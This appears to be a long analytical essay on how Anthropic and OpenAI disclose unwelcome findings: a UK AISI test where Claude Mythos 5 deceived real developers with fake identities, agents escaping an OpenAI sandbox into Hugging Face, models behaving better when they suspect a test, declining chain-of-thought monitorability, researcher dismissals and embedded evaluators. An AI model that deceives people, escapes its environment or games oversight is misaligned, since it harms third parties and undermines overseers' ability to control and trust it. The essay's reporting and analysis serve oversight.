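Quiz scores seemed to depend on how participants used the assistant. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny. Participants also chose their own approach, so better programmers may have been more likely to ask only about concepts.

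The quiz came minutes after the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether the AI group would still be behind a year later. It tested an assistant in the sidebar of an online coding platform, although Saunders's essay says it tested Claude Code.

Other researchers have had mixed results. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similar experiment with 55 participants. Immediately afterwards, 85% of those who had worked without AI could recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. But *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a study of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an AI assistant raised later test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Anthropic could have decided that its trial of 52 people was too small to publish, given that some OpenAI staff thought a study of 981 was too small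 to act on.

### Anthropic's account of a British government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connected and switched off the usual safeguards. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it tried to deceive software developers unconnected to the test. They did not accept what it sent them, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

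UK AISI's *Incident Report* announced on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had used fake identities in a test, so Anthropic couldn't have kept this secret. Anthropic could still have described the conduct gently, but its assessment, published on 23 October, called it "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic said it had never seen this kind of deception of real people in an earlier incident or in its own tests.

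To find out what had driven the behaviour, Anthropic replayed the run many times without a real internet connection. The model began the attack in 83% of replays that started from early points. When researchers edited its earlier reasoning to note that real people might get hurt, the rate fell to 13%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped by itself in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the edits made clear that the developers were real.

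On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own testing and described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation in a longer analysis. It now thought the model had been biased towards believing it was in a simulation, and admitted it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, and acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe.

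The investigation by AISI, the British institute, provides a check on Anthropic's October assessment. Anthropic reported that its newer models began the attack in 0% to 13% of replays, but AISI warned that newer Claude models also said more often that someone was testing them, so they may have behaved better because they suspected a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's technical report (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that the attack would hurt real people. The researchers also found similar behaviour in other companies' models, a point in Anthropic's favour that the company could not have made as credibly itself.

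### Why these findings got through

Outside discovery is the simplest explanation, but it works for only some of the cases.

| Finding | Would the public have learned of it anyway? |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's flattery | It already had |
| Worse outcomes among heavy ChatGPT users | Probably, since MIT researchers took part |
| Claude users handing over personal decisions | Probably not in any detail |
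| Programmers learning less with AI | Probably, from similar experiments |
| Claude's conduct in the British test | It already had |

Outside pressure can also lead a company to look for problems. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had got into another company's systems, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It found the fourth incident while collecting records for METR, an outside evaluator. As far as we know, nobody had hidden the January incident, but Anthropic did not notice it for about seven months.

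But outsiders can discover such things only if they have access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without first submitting it to AISI, the first time it had done so. The release came a month after AISI's embarrassing announcement, but the timing may be a coincidence, since Anthropic had limited the model to American organisations and said it was working with the US government to widen access.

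Scientific norms probably explain more about the two studies from January 2026. Nobody outside Anthropic could have analysed 1.5 million private conversations, so the company could have dropped that study at little risk. But researchers want to publish what they find, and some joined AI companies on the understanding that they could. *Who's in Charge?* had four authors, two of whom worked outside Anthropic and might have objected if the company had suppressed the paper. Google's researchers shared these norms, but the company's lawyers still edited their papers, so the norms seem to have an effect only where managers tolerate them.

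Anthropic's managers have a commercial reason to tolerate bad news. The company presents itself as the AI developer that takes the dangers seriously, and a frank report about Claude supports that image, even though it may harm Claude's reputation. Such a report can also support the company's policy aims. In its September analysis, Anthropic cited the difficulty of making models behave as a reason for a coordinated slowdown in advanced AI development.

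Anthropic's brand gives it a reason to publish evidence that AI is dangerous, but also a reason to hold back evidence that its own precautions don't work. Its admission that its tests before release had failed is therefore hard to explain by the brand alone, because customers who choose Anthropic for its caution are paying for those tests. The same is true of its decision to withdraw its July explanation, which made the company look hasty. But Anthropic made both admissions after agreeing to let METR investigate the incidents, so it may have expected METR to reach the same conclusions.

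The study of programmers was probably the least damaging to publish. It suggests that AI assistants in general can get in the way of learning, so it gives customers no reason to switch from Claude to ChatGPT. Anthropic also mentions Claude Code's learning modes in its summary, so the finding mildly promotes them. The study of dependence was riskier to publish because every conversation in it was with Claude.

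Legal duties explain very little about these decisions. California and the European Union now require AI developers to report certain serious incidents, but those rules took effect after the flattery episode, and the reports go to officials, not the public. Neither set of rules would require a company to publish disappointing quiz scores. Even for the incidents in summer 2026, it was unclear what companies had to tell the public, and The Record noted that the disclosures had raised questions about disclosure standards. According to Bot Mutiny, Philadelphia's police called a two-month delay "unacceptable" after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had sent them an invented tip about a homicide during a test.

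### Why published bad news doesn't rule out secrets

A company that reports four unwelcome findings may have made 12 and published only the mildest four. Publishing those may even make the other eight easier to hide, because readers will assume the company would have disclosed anything worse.

A company can also be open about one subject and guarded about another. OpenAI published a detailed account of its mistake with HH in May 2025, but seven months later *Wired*'s sources accused it of avoiding research on economic harm. Anthropic published the September analysis of its models' misconduct, but METR later said that Anthropic's August risk report understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Candour about a chatbot's behaviour is weak evidence of candour about jobs or the pace of AI development, because different managers review the work and different interests are at stake.

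A company could make its openness easier to check by committing to repeat a measurement. Sharma and colleagues have released the instructions they used to rate conversations, so Anthropic could apply them to a week of conversations every December and publish the rates whatever they were. Outsiders would notice if the figures stopped appearing, whereas they can't notice the absence of a study nobody has announced. OpenAI could do the same with ChatGPT. In September 2026 Anthropic promised a regular process for publishing what it learns about its models' behaviour, with clear criteria for what it reports and when. If it also publishes the criteria, outsiders will at least be able to check its reporting against them.

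## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, at least two of whom had worked closely with outside groups. OpenAI says the researchers broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researchers say they were doing their jobs. Outside evaluators can read an AI company's records, but they usually need an employee to explain them. That employee has to decide, perhaps several times a day, what she may tell an outsider, and she could lose her job if her employer later disagrees.

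### From the Hugging Face break-in to the dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, into the company for six days to investigate, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026). METR published a detailed report in late August.

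On 1 September *The Information* published an article, based on a leak, about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make such models harder to monitor. On 12 September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI told CBS News in a statement that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, CBS News, 2026). The researchers said nothing publicly until 8 October, when they published a letter to three bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. OpenAI replied publicly the next day.

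Twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives asked Altman at the end of October to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026). They also wanted the company to keep its pause on a new model until there was independent oversight.

### What the researchers say

All three worked on making advanced AI safe and were particularly interested in whether people can tell what a model is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other software can check it for signs that the model is planning something harmful. A model is monitorable to the extent that these checks catch such plans.

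Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describe their work at the company:

- Tomek Korbak helped write OpenAI's safety strategy and looked for the cause of a drop in monitorability in the Astra models. He was METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation.
- Jasmine Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up. A petition that 394 OpenAI employees signed made the term popular.
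- Mikita Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. He also worked with other companies on commitments to keep models monitorable.

The drop in monitorability is an unwelcome finding, but OpenAI had not hidden the general trend. The researchers quote its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying publicly that monitorability is "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". The cause of the drop is probably more sensitive, because explaining it could reveal how OpenAI builds its models. Nobody has shown that OpenAI dismissed anyone over this finding.

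The researchers deny leaking to *The Information* and write that the article hurt their efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also deny telling the press about their dismissals. They had heard rumours about a board-level memo that someone had shared, but OpenAI never raised this with them, and they believe the allegation is based on a mistake.

The researchers don't deny sharing material with outside groups. They argue that they acted within their roles and followed the normal practice of the time. They say employees "were encouraged to draw on the expertise of independent safety organizations", and that the Hugging Face investigation was so unusual that OpenAI was developing its policies as it went along. By their account, Korbak tried to follow those policies as they stood, and Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing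 them, checked with his managers, and discussed his work with board members and senior executives.

An earlier case makes it less certain that everyone at OpenAI accepted this practice. In 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that his supposed leak was a brainstorming document he shared with outside researchers, and that OpenAI told him he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal. Anyone who remembered the case had reason to think that sharing a document with outside researchers could be risky.

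In their letter, the three ask the oversight bodies to make sure that OpenAI:

- keeps its promise to embed outside safety auditors in the company;
- avoids developments that would make its models even harder to monitor, for as long as it relies on monitoring for safety;
- reaffirms that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and explains clearly how they may work with outside safety groups.

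The three researchers don't ask for their jobs back or for a review of their dismissals. They feared OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to stop working with METR, but that hasn't happened. In November, OpenAI named METR as one of its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

### What OpenAI says

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company said the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) reports that it also praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas.

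OpenAI gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff on 7 October, the day before the researchers went public. The leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with their recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company also said the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

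The researchers have described what OpenAI told them when it dismissed them:

| | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove the access, and within minutes reported opening a sensitive email by accident |

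OpenAI has not publicly confirmed these reasons. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and said the reason was how they had handled information. They also agree, at least in general terms, that outside assessors should work inside OpenAI, that advanced models should stay monitorable, and that staff should be free to raise safety concerns.

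OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and whether this was the real reason for firing them. Balesni called the firings "pretextual" and believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI calls its policies "clear", while the researchers say it was still working out the policies for the investigation. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI had clear general rules on confidential information but had not settled what METR was allowed to know.

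Much of the evidence that could settle the dispute is not public:

- the information that OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, and who received it (Bloomberg reported that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, according to Nolan)
- the rule that each of them is supposed to have broken, and its wording at the time
- the messages in which Balesni checked with his managers, and their replies
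- how OpenAI treats other employees who do similar things

Researchers at AI companies handle confidential material every day, and many have probably broken some rule about it. A company that wanted to get rid of a critic could therefore search for a real violation and punish it. To rule this out, outsiders would need to know whether OpenAI would also fire an employee who sent equally sensitive material to a potential business partner without permission. Outsiders faced the same difficulty when Google fired Margaret Mitchell in 2021, also over confidential files.

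OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little in public. It can't describe a secret in detail without giving some of it away, and employers often avoid discussing former staff. But it could have told the three researchers privately which rules they broke. Korbak says he received no details and nothing in writing.

METR, which heard Korbak's account directly, declined to comment to NPR on the firings. A court may never examine the firings, since Charlie Bullock, a policy specialist at the research group LawAI, wrote on X that he knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety groups. California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. The lawsuit could bring out documents about the investigation that Korbak and Balesni worked on, though it isn't about their dismissals.

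### How unclear rules can stop permitted disclosures

Confidentiality rules can keep findings inside a company even when nobody intends them to. Suppose a researcher knows ten things that would help an outside evaluator. Her employer's rules clearly allow her to share six, clearly forbid two and are vague about the other two. Normally she shares the six and asks her manager about the vague ones. Then the company dismisses a colleague for something the researcher had thought was allowed, and doesn't explain why. She can no longer be sure about the six, so she may share only two of them, or wait for the evaluator to ask, and the evaluator may never ask about a problem that only she has noticed.

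The risk is greatest for employees who talk to outsiders most. If each message to an evaluator has a one in 1,000 chance of being treated as a violation, an employee who sends five messages has a 0.5% chance of getting into trouble, and one who sends 200 has about an 18% chance. The technical contact for an investigation has to send many messages, so the employees best placed to help an evaluator have the most reason to be careful, or to turn down the job.

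This can happen even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three. Their former colleagues don't know what the three did, so they can't tell how to avoid doing the same. Morrison and Milliken's theory of silence predicts that staff will come up with their own explanation, which may be more frightening than the truth. Wang has already offered one, writing that anyone who works closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

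OpenAI still has to enforce its rules. If it ignored serious leaks, it would probably trust its staff and evaluators with less information, and outsiders would learn less as a result. To avoid frightening people, it could publish examples of what staff may share, with whom and after whose approval. It could also name somebody who must answer questions within a day or two, and promise not to punish anyone who follows the answer. None of this would require OpenAI to reveal what the three researchers did.

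The researchers say their former colleagues are afraid, and they may well have heard this from those colleagues. But they have an obvious interest in making the claim, just as OpenAI does in playing it down. Better evidence would come from comparing how much permitted information staff shared with outsiders before and after 1 October. The comparison would have to exclude forbidden disclosures, because the rules are meant to stop those, so someone would first have to define which kinds of information are permitted.

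Even then, OpenAI's agreements with METR and the other assessors could distort the comparison by increasing contact or moving it into official meetings. Counting how often employees volunteer problems the assessors hadn't asked about might be more revealing. If that number fell sharply at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, and OpenAI's staff said in an anonymous survey that they had held back things they believed they were allowed to share, the case for a chilling effect would be fairly strong. If staff asked for permission more often but then shared as much as before, the dismissals would only have made them more careful.

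### Safety teams that closed

A finding can also get lost when the team responsible for it disappears. OpenAI has broken up several of its safety teams since 2024:

| Team | What it was for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI much smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in 2024 and said it would integrate the work more deeply across its research |
| AGI readiness | Preparing OpenAI and society for AGI | OpenAI moved its members to other teams when Miles Brundage left in October 2024 |
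| Mission alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission of benefiting everyone | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees |
| Preparedness | Assessing whether models posed catastrophic risks | The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded it in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, would become the company's chief futurist. He has since left.

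The preparedness team is the most important of the four here, because it was supposed to decide how dangerous OpenAI's models were. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) summarises the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI gave responsibility for risks such as biological and cyber threats to senior staff in existing teams. Apparently nobody lost their job. The company described the change as streamlining ahead of its expected stock market listing. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had disbanded the team, but largely matched the report's account of the new arrangement, saying that the research leaders for these risks all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

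The preparedness team had also changed leaders often. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela took over in July 2024 and quietly stepped down the next spring to work on health care, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and led the team for about five months. He now works on the implications of self-improving AI.

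Suppose a member of such a team notices that a model performs worse on dangerous biology questions when it seems to detect that it is being tested. She writes this down and plans to investigate, but then the company splits up the team. The new head of biological risk may think the problem belongs to the people who design tests, and the test designers may think it belongs to biology. Nobody has to deal with the finding, even though nobody has rejected it or told her to keep quiet. If she has moved to another project, her new manager may not want her to spend time on it.

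There are good arguments for spreading safety work across a company. Colleagues can send warnings to a central team and then forget about them, while a biologist who works beside the engineers can ask them to fix a problem the same day. Someone at OpenAI could evidently still act on an unwelcome result after the reorganisation. In early August, the company slowed the development of its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached what it called a critical threshold.

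But a model that passes a named threshold is hard to overlook. Early signs that don't yet belong to any category, like the odd biology results, are more likely to get lost in a reorganisation. Before closing a team, a company could guard against this by listing the team's unresolved findings and giving each one a new owner and a decision date. An outside assessor could check the list six months later. OpenAI has not said whether it made such a list for any of these teams.

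## Outside evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside assessors can check what happened to a closed team's findings only if the company lets them read those findings. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began hosting embedded evaluators, who belong to outside organisations but work inside an AI company to assess its models or practices. They see internal evidence and have their own right to publish, so the company no longer decides alone what the public learns.

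Until recently, outsiders mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that these tests come too late to catch harm a model may do while the company's own staff are using it, often long before customers get it. Testing the model also can't show how well the company monitors it, which affects how dangerous it is. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that nobody could have caught the Hugging Face incident by testing a finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

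### Anthropic's agreement with METR

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team.

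Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can, however, require narrow redactions. The company says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of how it trains its models. Evaluators are supposed to read this material on the public's behalf and publish their reasoning. Anthropic also says they shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

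Anthropic also works with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and narrower rights to publish. There may be good reasons for this, since someone who tests a model's knowledge of viruses doesn't need to read the company's training plans. But a company that works with several evaluators on different terms could send its most awkward questions to one that can't say much in public.

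### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a defined task:

- Apollo has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the company's control over them or their successors, and whether OpenAI would notice.
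- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can set its own priorities within that run and examine saved versions of the model from different stages of training. The two have also provisionally agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
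- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI find problems during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. The assessors receive what OpenAI thinks each task requires, which is much less than an employee could learn by walking around and asking questions. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible.

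By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), and other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite finding. Apollo could say this publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". If Apollo had lacked that right, readers might have taken an inconclusive report as mildly good news about OpenAI's models.

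Apollo also agreed to publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. The rule stops an evaluator from presenting one person's mistaken remark as fact, and it works well enough when the evaluator can check the claim. If an employee says that a monitoring system was off for two weeks, Apollo can ask for the logs. But if she says that her manager talked her out of a study, there may be no record of it, and Apollo would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story.

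The two companies' arrangements compare as follows:

| | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Like an employee's | Chosen for each task; can include source code, training data and talks with staff |
| Scope | Risks from Anthropic's models and how it manages them | Agreed with each assessor beforehand |
| Veto | None | None over conclusions, but Apollo can't publish unconfirmed statements by employees |
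| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can have confidential information removed, but in Apollo's case not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Delay | METR published its November assessment a week after finishing its work at Anthropic | OpenAI can ask for delays |
| Funding | METR takes no payment but gets free use of models | METR takes no payment; Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role resembles contract work |
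| Who can end it | No law obliges Anthropic to keep METR | No law obliges OpenAI to continue; Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks |

An evaluator can find it hard to stay independent of a company rich enough to buy it. *The Information* reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more useful on its own. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an evaluator that hopes for such an offer has a reason not to annoy the company it is evaluating.

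### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

In November METR published its first big assessment of Anthropic since the October announcement. It was about how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. If each model helps to build the next, there may be less time to notice and fix problems.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models and learned when most employees first got access to them. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received a chance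 to try the unreleased models.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, meaning those with clear instructions and a result that can be graded. They wouldn't have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. Their estimate drew partly on an index that combines a model's scores on many tests:

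| Calculation from the index | Speed compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The narrow confidence interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumptions, such as how difficult the tests are, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The index alone therefore can't rule out that Anthropic had hardly sped up. METR said the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

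METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though it was very unsure. In informal polls, staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as weak evidence, but it is consistent with overall progress doubling. If AI makes half of the work 12 times faster and the other half is waiting for models to train, the whole job becomes only about 1.8 times faster.

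### What Anthropic redacted, and why

Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions, but METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether METR's findings depended on that material. Its write-up included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These disclosures make the redactions much less misleading than the edits at Google and Meta, where readers of the finished documents couldn't tell that lawyers had removed anything. But METR found some of the redactions hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

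Anthropic's reason is plausible, and anyone worried about a race between AI companies should also want faster ways of building models to stay secret. Anthropic also left the conclusion unchanged, though the doubling would have been the obvious thing to remove if the company had mainly wanted to hide bad news.

But the doubling was not especially bad news for Anthropic. Amodei had already named AI's growing role in building AI as his first concern when he called for the industry to slow down, and a company preparing to sell shares may not mind investors reading that its research is going quickly. A finding that Anthropic's safeguards don't work would be a harder test of its openness. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. METR published a similar report about OpenAI's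 systems in October.

The November assessment is also an imperfect test of the new agreement, because about nine of its 11 weeks came before the October announcement. The redaction rights METR describes sound broader than the "narrow" redactions Anthropic had promised. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and almost everything METR had gone there to find out was non-public.

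### The two versions of the August risk report

METR's access was probably most valuable for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would automate AI research. In it, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

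A difference of 0.03 matters because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the automation of research, and a figure near two seems to be close to it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic was confident that the models hadn't crossed it.

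The public sentence wasn't false, since it matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the doubt that a regulator would have needed to know about. Trade secrecy doesn't explain the omission very well, because learning that Anthropic's research might be more than twice as fast would hardly help a competitor build a better model. Perhaps whoever shortened the private version thought the qualification was fussy. METR criticized how the report informed readers, but its criticism doesn't establish that anyone meant to mislead them.

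Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who is responsible for its safety policy, agreed with much of what METR had found. Brinsa cites an Associated Press report of his post on X, in which he said that AI was making the company's research faster but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". McCandlish conceded that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might help other laboratories speed up. His defence is a better answer to a complaint about the assessment than to the one about the August report.

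On 10 November, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic therefore accepted the practical conclusion without conceding that METR was right about the models it had in July. The timing makes it seem fairly likely that METR's review prompted the announcement, but this isn't clear.

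METR had criticized Anthropic's reasoning before. In May METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent section of the company's February report and found that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much about the overall risk. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version and to Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

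### Trusting a conclusion without its evidence

METR wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". How much they learn from the assessment depends on how reliable they think METR is. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 30% chance that Anthropic's progress has doubled. If she believes METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when it was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, the assessment should raise her estimate to 63%. If she thinks the figures are 60% and 40%, it should rise only to 39%. If she could see the evidence, she could judge for herself whether METR had read it correctly.

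METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might well have read it differently. Outsiders can argue about the published index, and could decide that 1.4 is a better figure than 1.9, but they can't check METR's reading of the redacted evidence, which it also used to reach its estimate.

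Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, had worried about this before the assessment came out. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled rules for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Researchers will have trouble developing such rules if they can't see the evidence and argue about it, so on this view, evaluators who publish only their verdicts could slow the research needed to make those verdicts trustworthy.

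Anthropic could reduce the problem by letting a second organisation read the same evidence and reach its own conclusion before talking to METR. Two evaluators could still make the same mistake, but readers would depend less on one team. The company could also set a date for releasing what it has redacted. A training method valuable in November 2026 may be common knowledge two years later, and scientists could then check METR's judgement of it.

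The agreements also don't cover many of the unwelcome findings that researchers and their employers have fought over. OpenAI's assessors are examining whether models behave safely during training and internal use. They have no obvious reason to ask whether Chris Lehane's team set aside a study of career advice or electricity use, or whether the company has measured how ChatGPT affects lonely people. METR's work at Anthropic also concerns dangerous models. An outsider with a full list of a company's internal studies could compare them with what the company published, as Turner's team did with antidepressant trials, but neither company has hired anyone to do this.

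### Access that a company can withdraw

METR depends on Anthropic and OpenAI for access, though they don't pay it. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, but that companies give it access and free use of their models. METR has other funding, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But donors can't give it access to Anthropic's unreleased models, and an evaluator without access has much less to publish.

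Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. He also doubts METR's independence, quoting its own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. He writes that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

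The social ties are a weakness, but METR's record is better than this argument suggests. It publicly criticised Anthropic's February report, and Anthropic gave it more access in August. It then criticised the August report. Evaluators mainly afraid of losing their invitation would probably have kept quieter. But Anthropic wants a reputation for caution and gains something from a respected outsider's criticism. METR has yet to publish a finding that would stop Anthropic from launching a major product, so nobody knows what either organisation would do then.

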